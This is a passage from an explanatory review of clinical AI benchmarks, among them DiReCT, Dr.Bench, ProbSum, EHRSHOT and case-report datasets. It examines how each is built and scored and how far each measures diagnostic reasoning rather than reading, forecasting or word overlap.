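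They added a single finding to each of 73 of the 511 notes, or about one in seven. Wang, Chang and Qian (2025) acknowledge in *MIMIC-IV-Ext-DiReCT*, the official data release, that this choice "compromises the fidelity of our dataset" to the original notes. A separate file lists each altered note and the added text, so researchers can leave these notes out or restore them.

Adding one finding to the notes of these 73 patients raised GPT-4 turbo's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.55 when the model was given only the trees, and from 0.26 to 0.59 when it was also given the premises.

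The original versions may be the more interesting test, since doctors often have to decide without the confirming result. On these notes, GPT-4 turbo reached the recorded diagnosis in 24 cases with the trees alone, sometimes for absurd reasons, such as treating a cough as proof of bacterial pneumonia. With the premises it reached the diagnosis in only 19, but in 13 cases, up from seven, it stopped partway down the tree because it found no adequate support for the next step. Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between guessing and caution. DiReCT's accuracy score does not reward caution, since a model that stops at "suspected pneumonia" because the culture is missing gets the same zero as one that diagnoses asthma.

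### How far to trust the automatic judge

To check Llama 3 8B's judgements, three physicians reviewed GPT-4 turbo's output on 100 notes and decided which findings and reasons matched the reference. A match counted if at least two of them agreed. Llama 3 8B's judgements agreed with the physicians' on 89% of findings and 84% of reasons. GPT-4 turbo did only slightly better as the judge, at 90% and 88%, so Wang and colleagues kept Llama 3 8B, which was cheaper.

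The check is reassuring but has weaknesses. Two of the physicians were cardiologists and the third was a gastroenterologist, so they were often judging notes outside their field. The published confidence intervals must also contain a mistake, because all four averages lie outside their intervals. The 89%, for example, has an interval of 84.4% to 87.8%. The two automatic judges also disagreed about roughly a fifth of the reasons GPT-4 turbo gave and about a quarter of those from Llama 3 70B.

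The choice of judge seems to matter little for the overall result. When GPT-4 turbo replaced Llama 3 8B as the judge, no score changed by more than 0.05, and GPT-4 turbo still beat Llama 3 70B on explanations. Small differences between models are less reliable, especially on the complete explanation score, where one disputed reason can noticeably change a note's result.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

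GPT-4 turbo and Llama 3 are now several generations old. Later studies have reused DiReCT's notes but changed the task or the scoring, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 results.

In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) made a task from 100 of the notes and scored models against a checklist of about 11 items per case. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 46.0 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 35.2, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.1, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 21.4. That order is hard to believe as a ranking of medical reasoning, and it may partly reflect how closely each model's answer resembled the reference's layout.

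By contrast, *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 87 clinical text tasks, removes the reasoning from DiReCT. It turns DiReCT into two labelling tasks, one with 25 diseases and one with 55 discharge diagnoses, and instructs models not to explain their answers. The longer list is coarser than DiReCT's own endpoints, since it has a single entry for heart failure. In this form, DiReCT drops from level 3 to level 2 on the first section's scale. A model's "DiReCT score" in a ranking may refer to either version, so it is worth checking which one was used.

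A third study, *MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did ask for reasons. It drew 50 notes at random and had models list and rank candidate diseases themselves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, put the correct diagnosis first in 29% of cases and in its top ten in 47%. The MultiDx system, which gives the same model web search and a library of earlier cases, raised these to 33% and 59%. The gain in first-place diagnoses amounts to two patients. The share of the physicians' reasoning steps that the answers covered rose more, from 47% to 67%, but asking DeepSeek-R1 to revise its own answers also raised it to 66%. This share measures recall and does not penalize padding, so it is much more lenient than the complete explanation score.

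DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 29% without a list of diagnoses to choose from, while GPT-4 turbo scored 0.61 with one, so the scores don't show that DeepSeek-R1 was worse at diagnosis.

Newer models do far better at choosing a diagnosis from a fixed list. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which, like DiReCT, draws its cases from MIMIC-IV, gave models full information about each patient in one of its tests. Six of the seven set-ups chose the right diagnosis in 87% to 90% of cases, and even a very small model did so in 82%. The cases and the list differ from DiReCT's, so the comparison is loose, but a current model would probably score well above 0.61 on DiReCT. It is unclear how much the explanation scores would rise, because none of these later studies calculated them.

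### What DiReCT leaves out

Every patient in DiReCT has exactly one diagnosis. Wang and colleagues chose notes without secondary discharge diagnoses because the relationships between diseases were too complex to annotate. Hospital patients often have several conditions at once, and the hard part can be working out which one explains the current symptoms. For example, a patient with long-standing heart failure who becomes breathless may have worsening heart failure, pneumonia, or pneumonia that has made the heart failure worse, but DiReCT has no cases of the last kind.

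The model also chooses from a list that always contains the answer. For sudden chest pain that worsens on breathing in, the 25 categories include a heart attack, a clot in the lung, pneumonia and a tear in the aorta, but not a collapsed lung, inflammation of the sac around the heart or a strained muscle. There is no "none of these" option. Emergency physicians see many patients whose pain turns out to have a harmless cause, and recognising them is a large part of the job.

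The notes are complete, and doctors wrote them in hindsight. For common diseases, Wang and colleagues chose notes that contained all the evidence for the diagnosis, so messy or uncertain cases are underrepresented.

DiReCT gives the model all the results at once, so the model does not choose tests or treatment, or decide whether the patient can go home. For the woman with chest pain, ordering the CT scan could save her life, but a DiReCT note would already include the scan under "pertinent results". The model also never has to revise its assessment as results come in, a skill that ER-Reason tests.

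## What does Dr.Bench test, and how much of it is reasoning?

Dr.Bench (Diagnostic Reasoning Benchmark) is a set of six language tasks, most of which test reading or medical knowledge rather than diagnosis. Only one, problem summarization, requires a model to write down what is wrong with a hospital patient, and the model can read the treating doctor's own assessment while doing it. The benchmark doesn't score explanations. Gao and colleagues released it in 2022 and tested it on models that are very small by today's standards, so those scores are mainly of historical interest.

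### Three skills and six tasks

Dr.Bench tests three skills drawn from medical education research on how physicians reach a diagnosis: representing medical knowledge, understanding the evidence about a patient, and generating diagnoses. Gao and colleagues chose two language tasks for each skill. They wanted to move research beyond information extraction tasks, such as finding drug names in a note. These made up 47% of the 48 public tasks in their earlier review.

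| Skill | Task | What the model receives | What it writes | Score | Size (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MedNLI | Two sentences about a patient | Whether the first implies, contradicts or leaves open the second | Accuracy | 14,049 pairs (1,422) |
| Knowledge | Assessment and plan relations | The assessment and one part of the plan from a progress note | One of four labels | Macro F1 | 5,897 pairs (667) |
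| Evidence | emrQA | A discharge summary and a question | A phrase copied from the summary | Exact-match accuracy | 53,199 questions (5,346) |
| Evidence | SOAP labelling | A line of a progress note and the five lines before it | The line's section, and whether it opens that section | Accuracy | 134,089 lines (15,006) |
| Diagnosis | MedQA | A licensing-exam question | One of five letters | Accuracy | 12,725 questions (1,274) |
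| Diagnosis | Problem summarization | A progress note without its plan, or only the assessment | A list of problems | ROUGE-L | 2,783 diagnoses (341) |

Macro F1 averages a model's F1 scores for the four labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Gao and colleagues count ten datasets, apparently because emrQA combines data from five earlier competitions.

In MedNLI, the first sentence might mention a cough with blood-streaked sputum and the second might state that the patient has normal lungs. The answer is "contradiction", and a model needs only one piece of medical knowledge to answer correctly.

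The assessment-and-plan task is closer to clinical work. The assessment in a progress note sums up the patient's condition, and the plan goes through the problems one at a time. The model labels each problem as a main diagnosis ("direct"), a secondary one ("indirect"), one that the note doesn't otherwise mention ("neither") or no diagnosis at all ("not relevant"). In one example, the assessment mentions alcoholic cirrhosis and upper gut bleeding, the plan mentions anemia, and the right label is "direct". Gao and colleagues say this is because the anemia is the main cause of the other two, but that looks backwards, since bleeding causes anemia.

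The two evidence tasks, emrQA and SOAP labelling, test reading. One emrQA question asks which laboratory results bear on the return of a patient's tumour. The correct answer is "ct scan", so the model doesn't have to report what the scan showed. For SOAP labelling, Gao and colleagues deleted headings such as "Physical Exam", so the model has to recognise each section from its content. This task has 603 training notes, which Mehandru and colleagues mistook for the size of the whole benchmark.

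MedQA has a closed-book version, which gives the model only the question, and an open-book version, which adds five textbook passages found by keyword search.

### A progress note and its problem list

*Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the summarization task. A 72-year-old man with rectal cancer that has spread comes into hospital with severe diarrhea, which his doctors suspect is due to chemotherapy. He then starts vomiting blood and bleeding from the rectum. He also has SVC syndrome, a blockage of the large vein that returns blood from the upper body. The subjective section reports that an endoscopy found ulcers in his esophagus, stomach and duodenum, and the objective section records a temperature of 38.1°C and a heart rate of 122.

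The reference list has six entries: rectal cancer, SVC syndrome, diarrhea, bleeding in the gut, widespread ulcers in the upper gut, and acute kidney failure. A model can copy the cancer, SVC syndrome and diarrhea almost directly from the assessment. It can infer the bleeding from the vomited blood and the ulcers from the endoscopy. But the assessment does not mention kidney failure. Doctors usually diagnose that from rising blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, or from falling urine output, and those numbers belong in the objective section.

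A second patient in the Dr.Bench paper shows the same gap. That patient's list includes "hyperbilirubinemia elevated transaminases", meaning high blood levels of a bile pigment and of liver enzymes. To write this, a model has to notice the abnormal liver test results and know the medical terms for them. Doctors tend to record numbers in the objective section and name the problem in the plan, which the model doesn't see.

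The reference lists come from those plans. According to *Summarizing Patients' Problems from Hospital Progress Notes Using Pre-trained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2022), two medical students marked the problems under the supervision of two intensive care physicians. The students agreed well (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement was measured on only ten notes. They marked 1,404 problems as direct and 1,599 as indirect, and many of the indirect ones don't appear in the assessment. A list can also be incomplete, because it contains only what the treating doctor chose to write in that day's plan.

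### Why ROUGE-L is a weak measure of a diagnosis list

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, equals twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

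Suppose the reference is "heart attack; anemia; acute renal failure", which has six words.

| Model's list | Shared words in order | Calculation | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction; low red cell count; acute kidney injury | 1 | 2 × 1 ÷ (9 + 6) | 13 |
| Acute renal failure; anemia; heart attack | 3 | 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 6) | 50 |
| Heart failure; anemia; acute renal failure | 5 | 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 6) | 83 |

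The first two lists are medically correct, but the first uses synonyms and the second changes the order. The third gets the highest score even though it misses the heart attack.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged the problem with synonyms and also reported scores that compare meanings or medical concepts. These scores may not help much. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten automatic scores with medical professionals' ratings of diagnoses that GPT-3.5 wrote for 186 progress notes. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. The best of the ten, which uses a model trained on medical vocabulary, reached 0.19, and none was significantly better than ROUGE-L.

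### The 2022 baselines

Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of T5, a Google language model, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. Some versions had extra training on medical articles, textbooks and definitions, or hospital notes. All of them accepted at most 512 tokens, and the program cut off the rest. The average emrQA input has 1,093 tokens, so the models received less than half of it, and the answer could be in the missing part. For problem summarization, the input began with the assessment and ended with the objective section, so the cut removed laboratory values first.

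The models did best on MedNLI, with accuracies from 80% to 85%. Their macro F1 on assessment and plan relations was between 72 and 80. They labelled 54% to 60% of the SOAP lines correctly and answered 33% to 39% of the emrQA questions. On MedQA they scored between 19% and 25%, and guessing among the five options would give 20%.

Summarization scores were lower still. The best ROUGE-L was 18.7 when models were given only the assessment and 7.6 when they were given the whole note. (The paper's text gives the top whole-note score as 5.66, but its results table lists a model at 7.60.) The whole note contained more of the evidence, but the models mostly copied treatments and drugs from its objective section. In the example that Gao and colleagues analysed, no model produced a diagnosis that it had to infer. One changed "leukocytosis", a raised white cell count, to leukaemia, a cancer.

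Even the scores from the assessment alone don't show much diagnostic skill. In the earlier summarization paper, a program that only listed the medical terms it recognised in the assessment scored 13.5, while a T5 model trained on the task scored 14.8.

### ProbSum, the 2023 competition

ProbSum grew out of the summarization task. Its organisers put all 768 original notes into the training set, and an intensive care physician annotated 237 new notes, each from a different patient, for the test. Gao, Miller and colleagues (2023) had announced 300 test notes in *BioNLP Workshop 2023 Shared Task 1A*. Because the original notes include the ones that Dr.Bench uses for testing, training a model on ProbSum exposes it to the answers to Dr.Bench's summarization test. Researchers who use both need to separate the notes first.

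Eight teams took part. The University of Cambridge came first with a ROUGE-L of 32.8, followed by Manchester with 31.1 and the Pune Institute of Computer Technology with 27.4. The lowest score was 11.8. The organisers described the task as "far from solved" and compared the scores with a baseline of 18.8. That baseline comes from the 2022 paper and its 92 test notes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

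*CUED at ProbSum 2023* (Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues, 2023) describes the Cambridge system, which combined the predictions of several trained versions of Clinical-T5, a T5 model adapted to clinical text. From the candidate lists, the system picked the one that agreed best with the others. This is a sensible way to raise a word-overlap score, but it doesn't check whether the diagnoses fit the patient. Four teams answered the organisers' survey, and none had a clinician as a member or adviser. All four used the subjective and assessment sections, but only two added the objective section, which contains the laboratory values.

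### Results from larger models

Physicians often preferred GPT-4's problem lists to the reference lists. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 as many worked examples as would fit in its input. Five hospital physicians then compared its lists with the ProbSum references for 100 notes, without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-4's lists as significantly more complete and more concise. The study also tested summaries of radiology reports and patients' questions. Across all three kinds of summary, readers preferred the human version in only 19% of comparisons.

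For one note, GPT-4 listed low blood pressure, anemia and chronic lung disease, all missing from the reference, while the reference included a urinary infection that the physician reader thought was made up. ROUGE-L would have penalised GPT-4 for all of these differences. The reader may have misjudged the infection, because ProbSum's input leaves out the plan, and a problem that the treating doctor recorded only there would look invented. GPT-4 also made errors, including a false report of eosinophilia, a raised count of one type of white blood cell.

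Croxford and colleagues scored explanations as well as diagnoses, which neither Dr.Bench nor ProbSum does. They asked GPT-3.5 to explain its diagnoses, and raters checked each of the 828 sentences of explanation for misreadings of the note, wrong medical facts and faulty reasoning. The raters found little or no misreading in 94% of sentences and little or no faulty reasoning in 74%. The diagnoses were weaker. Raters judged 76% of them plausible but only 41% specific, and only 27 of the 186 lists left nothing out. GPT-3.5 gave mostly sound explanations but still missed problems, partly because its prompt asked for only the top three direct and indirect diagnoses.

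Language models' scores on MedQA have risen from chance level to near-expert. Some later studies use the questions differently. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* removed the answer options from 518 questions, so models had to produce their own answers. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 100 questions so that people could analyse its reasoning. Both set-ups come closer to testing reasoning than Dr.Bench's version, where the model writes one letter.

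### How much of it is reasoning

Very little of Dr.Bench tests clinical reasoning as the first section defined it. SOAP labelling and emrQA make up about 85% of the test items and involve no clinical decision, although Gao and colleagues report each task separately, so these items don't dominate the results. MedNLI mostly tests knowledge. MedQA and the assessment-and-plan task require some reasoning, but the exam writer or the treating doctor has already picked out the relevant facts.

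Gao and colleagues argue for including the simpler tasks because the three skills depend on each other, and a model that cannot understand a note is unlikely to diagnose the patient. A low score on these tasks is therefore informative, but a high score is less so. In their results, the same models that scored over 80% on MedNLI were close to guessing on MedQA.

Problem summarization is the best candidate for a test of reasoning, and *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* uses this task, ProbSum, as a test of diagnosis. But the model can read the assessment, where the doctor has already summarised the patient's main problems. DiReCT's developers removed this part of the note. The sample program for ProbSum offers three choices of input, all of which include the assessment. However, the data file stores each section separately, so researchers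 could easily give a model only the subjective and objective sections and see whether it reaches the doctor's conclusions. That would be a much better test, especially if clinicians judged the problem lists instead of researchers scoring them with ROUGE-L.

Even this version would cover only patients doctors have already admitted, since the progress notes come from intensive care. The most common diagnoses in ProbSum's test set include anemia, acute renal failure, sepsis and respiratory failure. If the woman with chest pain had gone to intensive care, the clot would probably have been in the first line of her progress note on the second day. A model could then put "pulmonary embolism" at the top of her problem list without having to choose between a clot and a heart attack.

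## What does EHRSHOT test, and why does it not assess reasoning?

EHRSHOT tests how well a model can use the coded part of a patient's record to forecast what will happen to them, such as a return to hospital or an abnormal blood test. It was designed to show whether a model trained in advance on millions of records needs fewer examples to learn such a forecast. The model gives only a probability for each case, with no explanation, so the benchmark does not assess the model's reasoning. At least one later paper still treats it as a test of clinical reasoning.

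### What the records contain

Each row of EHRSHOT's data is one event, with a patient number, a time, a code and sometimes a value. For the woman with chest pain, the rows would include codes for her knee replacement, her troponin result, a blood thinner and eventually a pulmonary embolism. The dataset has 41.6 million events, or about 6,200 per patient. It has no notes or images, so the radiologist's report on her CT scan would be missing, as would her doctor's reasons for ordering the scan.

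Wornow and colleagues moved billing codes to the end of each visit. Otherwise, a model making a prediction on the first night of a stay could use a diagnosis that doctors had not yet made.

The paper gives the average length of a patient's timeline as 59 years, but it counts from birth, so the figure is roughly the patients' average age. The records themselves cover far fewer years, since the underlying database only goes back to 1990.

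### The fifteen tasks

| Group | What the model forecasts | When it makes the forecast | How far ahead | Share of test cases in which it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational outcomes (3 tasks) | A stay of at least 7 days, readmission, or transfer to the ICU | End of the day of admission; for readmission, end of the day of discharge | The rest of the stay; for readmission, 30 days | 4% (ICU transfer) to 25% (long stay) |
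| Laboratory results (5) | Abnormal platelets, potassium, blood sugar, sodium or hemoglobin | Just before the result | That result | 0.8% (low blood sugar) to 24% (low sodium) |
| New diagnoses (6) | A first diagnosis of high blood pressure, high blood fats, pancreatic cancer, coeliac disease, lupus or heart attack | End of the day of discharge | One year | 0.9% (lupus, coeliac disease) to 13% (high blood fats) |
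| Chest X-ray (1) | Which of 14 findings the report will contain | 24 hours before the report | That report | 68% (at least one finding) |

Suppose the woman with chest pain goes home on 8 March. For the readmission task, the model makes its forecast at 11:59 pm that day, using every code in her record up to then. The label is positive if she is readmitted within 30 days, by 7 April, and negative otherwise. A readmission on the day of discharge doesn't count. The reason for her return doesn't affect the label, so coming back on 20 March because the blood thinner has made her bleed counts the same as any other readmission. If she went to a hospital outside Stanford's system, her record would probably not include that admission, and the label would be negative.

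The paper is inconsistent about when this forecast is made. Its written definition gives the day of admission, but its summary of prediction times gives the day of discharge. Discharge makes more sense because the 30 days start then.

Two of the operational tasks start at the end of the first day in hospital, by which time the patient has usually left the emergency department.

### How k-shot evaluation works

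A hospital may have only a few dozen cases of a rare disease from which to train a model. Wornow and colleagues therefore measure how a model's score changes with the number of examples, a procedure known as k-shot evaluation. For each task and each value of k, from 1 to 128, they follow the same steps:

1. They draw k positive cases, in which the event happened, and k negative cases from the training patients, and fit the model to them.
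2. They draw k more of each from a second group of patients and use these to choose the model's settings.
3. They score the model on every case in the test set, which consists of a third group of patients.
4. They do this five times and average the scores.

An "8-shot" result therefore uses 32 labelled cases. For chatbots, by contrast, "shots" usually means worked examples in the prompt. The coeliac task stops at 64 shots because it has only 62 positive training labels, and some of these appear twice at 64 shots.

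Wornow and colleagues compared two models. The simpler one counts how often each code, and each broader category it belongs to, appears in a patient's record before the prediction time. For example, a code for one kind of type 1 diabetes also counts towards diabetes in general. A large set of small decision trees then estimates the patient's risk from these counts.

The other is CLMBR-T-base, which works like a language model but with medical codes in place of words. Wornow and colleagues trained it on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in each timeline. The model does not change during the k-shot step. It turns each record into 768 numbers, and a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) learns from the k examples to convert those numbers into a risk. The weights are available to researchers, which was unusual for a model of coded records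 in 2023.

### What AUROC and AUPRC measure

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) measures how well the model avoids ranking negative cases among those with the highest predicted risk.

Suppose a model ranks ten discharged patients by their risk of readmission, and the two who return are ranked first and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one patient who returned and one who didn't. The first patient ranks above all eight who didn't return and the fourth ranks above six of them, so the AUROC is 14 ÷ 16 = 0.88. The AUPRC is usually calculated as the average of the precision at each patient who returned. The precision is 1 out of 1 at the first patient and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so the AUPRC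 is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC close to the share of positive cases, which is 0.2 here.

An AUPRC therefore means little without the share of positive cases. In *X-FEMR* (2026), a study of how to explain such models' predictions, CLMBR-T-base had an AUPRC of 0.417 for long stays. Only 24.2% of the cases were positive, so this was about 1.7 times the score expected from guessing. For ICU transfer, a much rarer event, the AUPRC was only 0.159, although the AUROC was slightly higher than for long stays (0.73 against 0.70).

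### The 2023 baselines

The pretrained model, CLMBR-T-base, beat the count-based model in all four groups of tasks when given 64 or fewer examples of each kind. Its lead was clearest between about 8 and 128 examples, and both models learned almost nothing from a single example. For new diagnoses, the count-based model did better with more than 64 examples.

Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training a model to predict the next code may prepare it badly for events up to a year away. Some diagnoses may also depend on a handful of codes, which decision trees can find quickly once they have enough cases.

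### Turning records into text

EHRSHOT's original baselines could not process ordinary language. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, tested whether general language models could do the same job without training on patient records. They replaced each code with its description, listed the descriptions one per line with any values and units, and cut the list off at 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model adapted to represent text as numbers, then encoded the list without writing an answer, and a logistic regression estimated the risk from those numbers, as with CLMBR-T-base.

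The scores below are average AUROCs using all the training data, from the peer-reviewed version of the same title by Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026). Their count-based model is stronger than the 2023 one because it also uses test values and the timing of events.

| Model | Operational outcomes | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
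| CLMBR-T-base | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Both combined | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.788 |
| Count-based model | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |

A general language model thus matched CLMBR-T-base, a model trained on millions of records from the same health system. It was significantly better on three tasks, worse on two and indistinguishable on ten. With eight examples it was better on four tasks and worse on one, and with 64 it was better on three and worse on two. The July 2026 article first gave the last two counts as two to zero and four to zero, which were the results for a different dataset. Hegselmann and colleagues corrected them in October.

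The count-based model had the highest average of the three single models, though the differences were within the margin of error. Pretraining mattered mostly when there were few examples. With eight examples, the language model beat the count-based model on eight tasks and did worse on none.

The language model's main advantage is that it can work across different hospitals. Hegselmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on the UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, where the models had to predict death, hospital admission and 23 diseases. CLMBR-T-base recognised only 16% of the codes there. The language model scored 0.751 against CLMBR-T-base's 0.736 and was significantly better on six of the 25 tasks. But it took nearly 22 hours to encode all the EHRSHOT cases, compared with six minutes for CLMBR-T-base.

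### Results from 2026

The best gains in 2026 came from rewriting the record before encoding it. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini summarize each patient's record for the task at hand, list risk factors, protective factors and unknowns, and weigh the evidence. A second model encoded the summary. This reached an AUROC of 0.701 with ten examples of each kind, against 0.597 for CLMBR-T-base, and 0.772 against 0.725 with all the data. These numbers aren't comparable with the table above, because the study used smaller samples for some tasks and averaged over tasks instead of groups. CLMBR-T-base remained ahead on operational outcomes.

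Models trained elsewhere can also do well on EHRSHOT. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes one that uses a different coding system, so the researchers had to translate EHRSHOT's codes first. The model beat CLMBR-T-base on all five laboratory tasks and on lupus, and was about equal on the other diagnoses and the operational outcomes. The lupus result depends on only 19 patients in the test set. In *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026), a pretrained model's AUROC for ICU admission rose from 0.68 with one example to 0.91 with 24, but for readmission it rose only from 0.57 to 0.75.

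Language models do worse when they have to make the forecast themselves. Demirel and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini to reason through each record and answer yes or no ten times, then used the share of yes answers as the predicted risk. It scored 0.644 without any training examples. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), untrained language models also fell far below every trained model on MIMIC-IV, and prompting them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further. GPT-5 Mini is a small model from 2025, so a current large one might do better.

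### Why a forecast is not reasoning

EHRSHOT is a level 1 benchmark, so it scores a model only on how its predicted risks compare with what happened later. A model that ranks the woman with chest pain as likely to return gets the same score whether it relied on her blood thinner, her age or a quirk in how Stanford codes visits.

The count-based model is the clearest evidence that a high score doesn't require clinical reasoning. It makes no differential diagnosis and has no knowledge of causes, yet it performs as well as the pretrained models when it has enough examples. Dates also seem to matter little. Hegselmann and colleagues found that a list of each code's latest occurrence, without dates, worked better than a list with basic date and time information. A doctor often needs to know the order of events, because chest pain three weeks after an operation suggests a clot much more strongly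 than chest pain three weeks before the operation.

Some of the tasks have shortcuts. When Demirel and colleagues examined their model for predicting low sodium, the most influential inputs were the patient's earlier sodium results. Earlier results help forecast low sodium, but they don't explain why it is low, which a doctor needs to know to treat it.

Their summaries contain what looks like reasoning. In an invented example, GPT-5 Mini describes a 72-year-old woman whose sodium has fallen over 24 days, and adds that she started a diuretic 12 days before the forecast and that this drug most often lowers sodium in the first week or two. EHRSHOT cannot score whether this is right. Demirel and colleagues also tested summaries with only the facts and no interpretation. With ten examples of each kind, the average AUROC fell from 0.701 to 0.687, and with all the data it barely changed (0.772 to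 0.770). The interpretation therefore helped mainly when there were few training examples.

A doctor could also reason perfectly about a patient's illness and still predict the outcome wrongly, because outcomes depend on more than medicine. For example, whether the patient returns to hospital within 30 days may depend on who looks after her at home.

*EHR-RAG* (2026) describes EHRSHOT as well suited to "evaluating long-horizon clinical reasoning", but reports only accuracy and F1 scores on four of its tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) uses the six diagnosis tasks to test AI agents, which pass if their predictions match or beat the count-based model's AUROC. This mostly tests whether an agent can build a prediction model. Wornow and colleagues present EHRSHOT as a way to compare technical approaches and don't claim that it tests reasoning. They acknowledge that its tasks "may not be the most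 clinically meaningful".

### What EHRSHOT can show that reasoning benchmarks cannot

EHRSHOT can test whether a model uses a patient's long history, which a benchmark of single notes cannot. CLMBR-T-base can take in up to 5,952 events, slightly fewer than the average EHRSHOT patient has.

Its labels, unlike DiReCT's, also don't depend on annotators' judgement.

The third advantage is calibration, which means that the risks a model gives match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of readmission, about 20 of them should return. Researchers need the outcomes of many patients to check this. AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration because they depend only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every risk leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), one model had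 the highest AUROC on all four MIMIC-IV tasks, but others were better calibrated on some measures, especially for predicting deaths.

### Selected patients from one health system

Wornow and colleagues chose the 6,739 patients from a database of 3.67 million so that each task would have enough positive cases, aiming for at least 128 in each of the three groups of patients. Where the event to be predicted was rare, they left out many of the negative cases. As a result, the chosen patients average about five times as many visits and nearly nine times as many recorded events as patients in the full database. The events to be predicted are also more common among them than among Stanford's patients in general, so a model that is well calibrated on EHRSHOT would probably overestimate risks on an ordinary ward.

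CLMBR-T-base also has a home advantage, because it learned from other patients of the same health system.

EHRSHOT's test set has too few cases of the rarest diseases to compare models. The 13 patients with coeliac disease account for only 21 positive labels. If a model ranked one of those 21 cases last instead of first, its AUROC for the task would fall by about 0.05. Its average over the six diagnosis tasks would then fall by 0.008, slightly more than the gap between CLMBR-T-base and Qwen3-Embedding-8B on those tasks.

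### HiRID-ICU, the intensive care counterpart

HiRID-ICU applies the same kind of test to intensive care, with much denser data and shorter forecasts. Monitors in the Bern ICU recorded most vital signs every two minutes, and Yèche and colleagues condensed these into five-minute steps. Two of the six tasks use data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient will die in the ICU and to classify the reason for admission. The other four, repeated throughout the stay, are to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours, respiratory failure within 12 hours, urine output over the next two hours, and the remaining length of stay.

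The labels come from measurements. For instance, circulatory failure means a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or treatment with a drug that supports it. The model predicts whether the patient will meet these criteria and doesn't have to identify the cause, such as bleeding, infection or a failing heart.

Simple methods did well here too. Decision trees that used only the current measurements had an AUPRC of 0.389 for predicting circulatory failure, against 0.368 for the best neural network, which used the patient's whole ICU history. Positive cases made up 4.1% of the test set, so both did far better than guessing. No model forecast the remaining stay well. The best was off by about 57 hours on average, when the median remaining stay was about 40 hours.

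## What do benchmarks built from published case reports add, and what do they distort?

A case report is an article in which doctors describe one patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. Many are free to read, so researchers can build benchmarks from thousands of cases that include the doctors' reasoning, without access to hospital records. But journals prefer unusual patients, and doctors write the reports after they know the diagnosis. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers turn an article into a test case. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed about 90% of cases correctly on one of these benchmarks and 18% on another.

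### How an article becomes a test case

To build these benchmarks, a language model usually splits each case report into three parts. The patient's presentation becomes the question, the final diagnosis becomes the reference answer, and the report's discussion becomes the reference reasoning.

One case in MedCaseReasoning concerns a patient with psychosis who has a transplanted liver and a history of Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The article's authors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or some other illness. Models are scored on whether they reach the same diagnosis and on whether they address the same three alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis" and addressed one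 of the three.

Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini convert the articles and choose a point in each at which to stop, so that the question would not give away the diagnosis. The same model rated how thoroughly each article describes the patient and how openly its authors explain their reasoning. All 897 test cases have high ratings for reasoning. Four physicians checked 100 converted cases and judged 98% free of invented details, but they found that only 92% had a diagnosis that was faithful to the article and that a reader could reasonably infer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some test cases are still impossible to solve and others still reveal the answer.

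### Four benchmarks and their scores

For MedCaseReasoning, each model answers every case ten times. The researchers report how often a single answer is right and how often at least one of the ten is, which they call "10-shot accuracy". A "shot" here is an attempt, not a training example as in EHRSHOT's k-shot tests. According to *MedGuideX* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, the judge model accepts synonyms, abbreviations and close paraphrases. Reasoning recall is the share of the article's reasons that the model's reasoning covers, averaged over cases. Unlike DiReCT's strictest score, it does not penalise extra reasons, because few articles list every valid reason.

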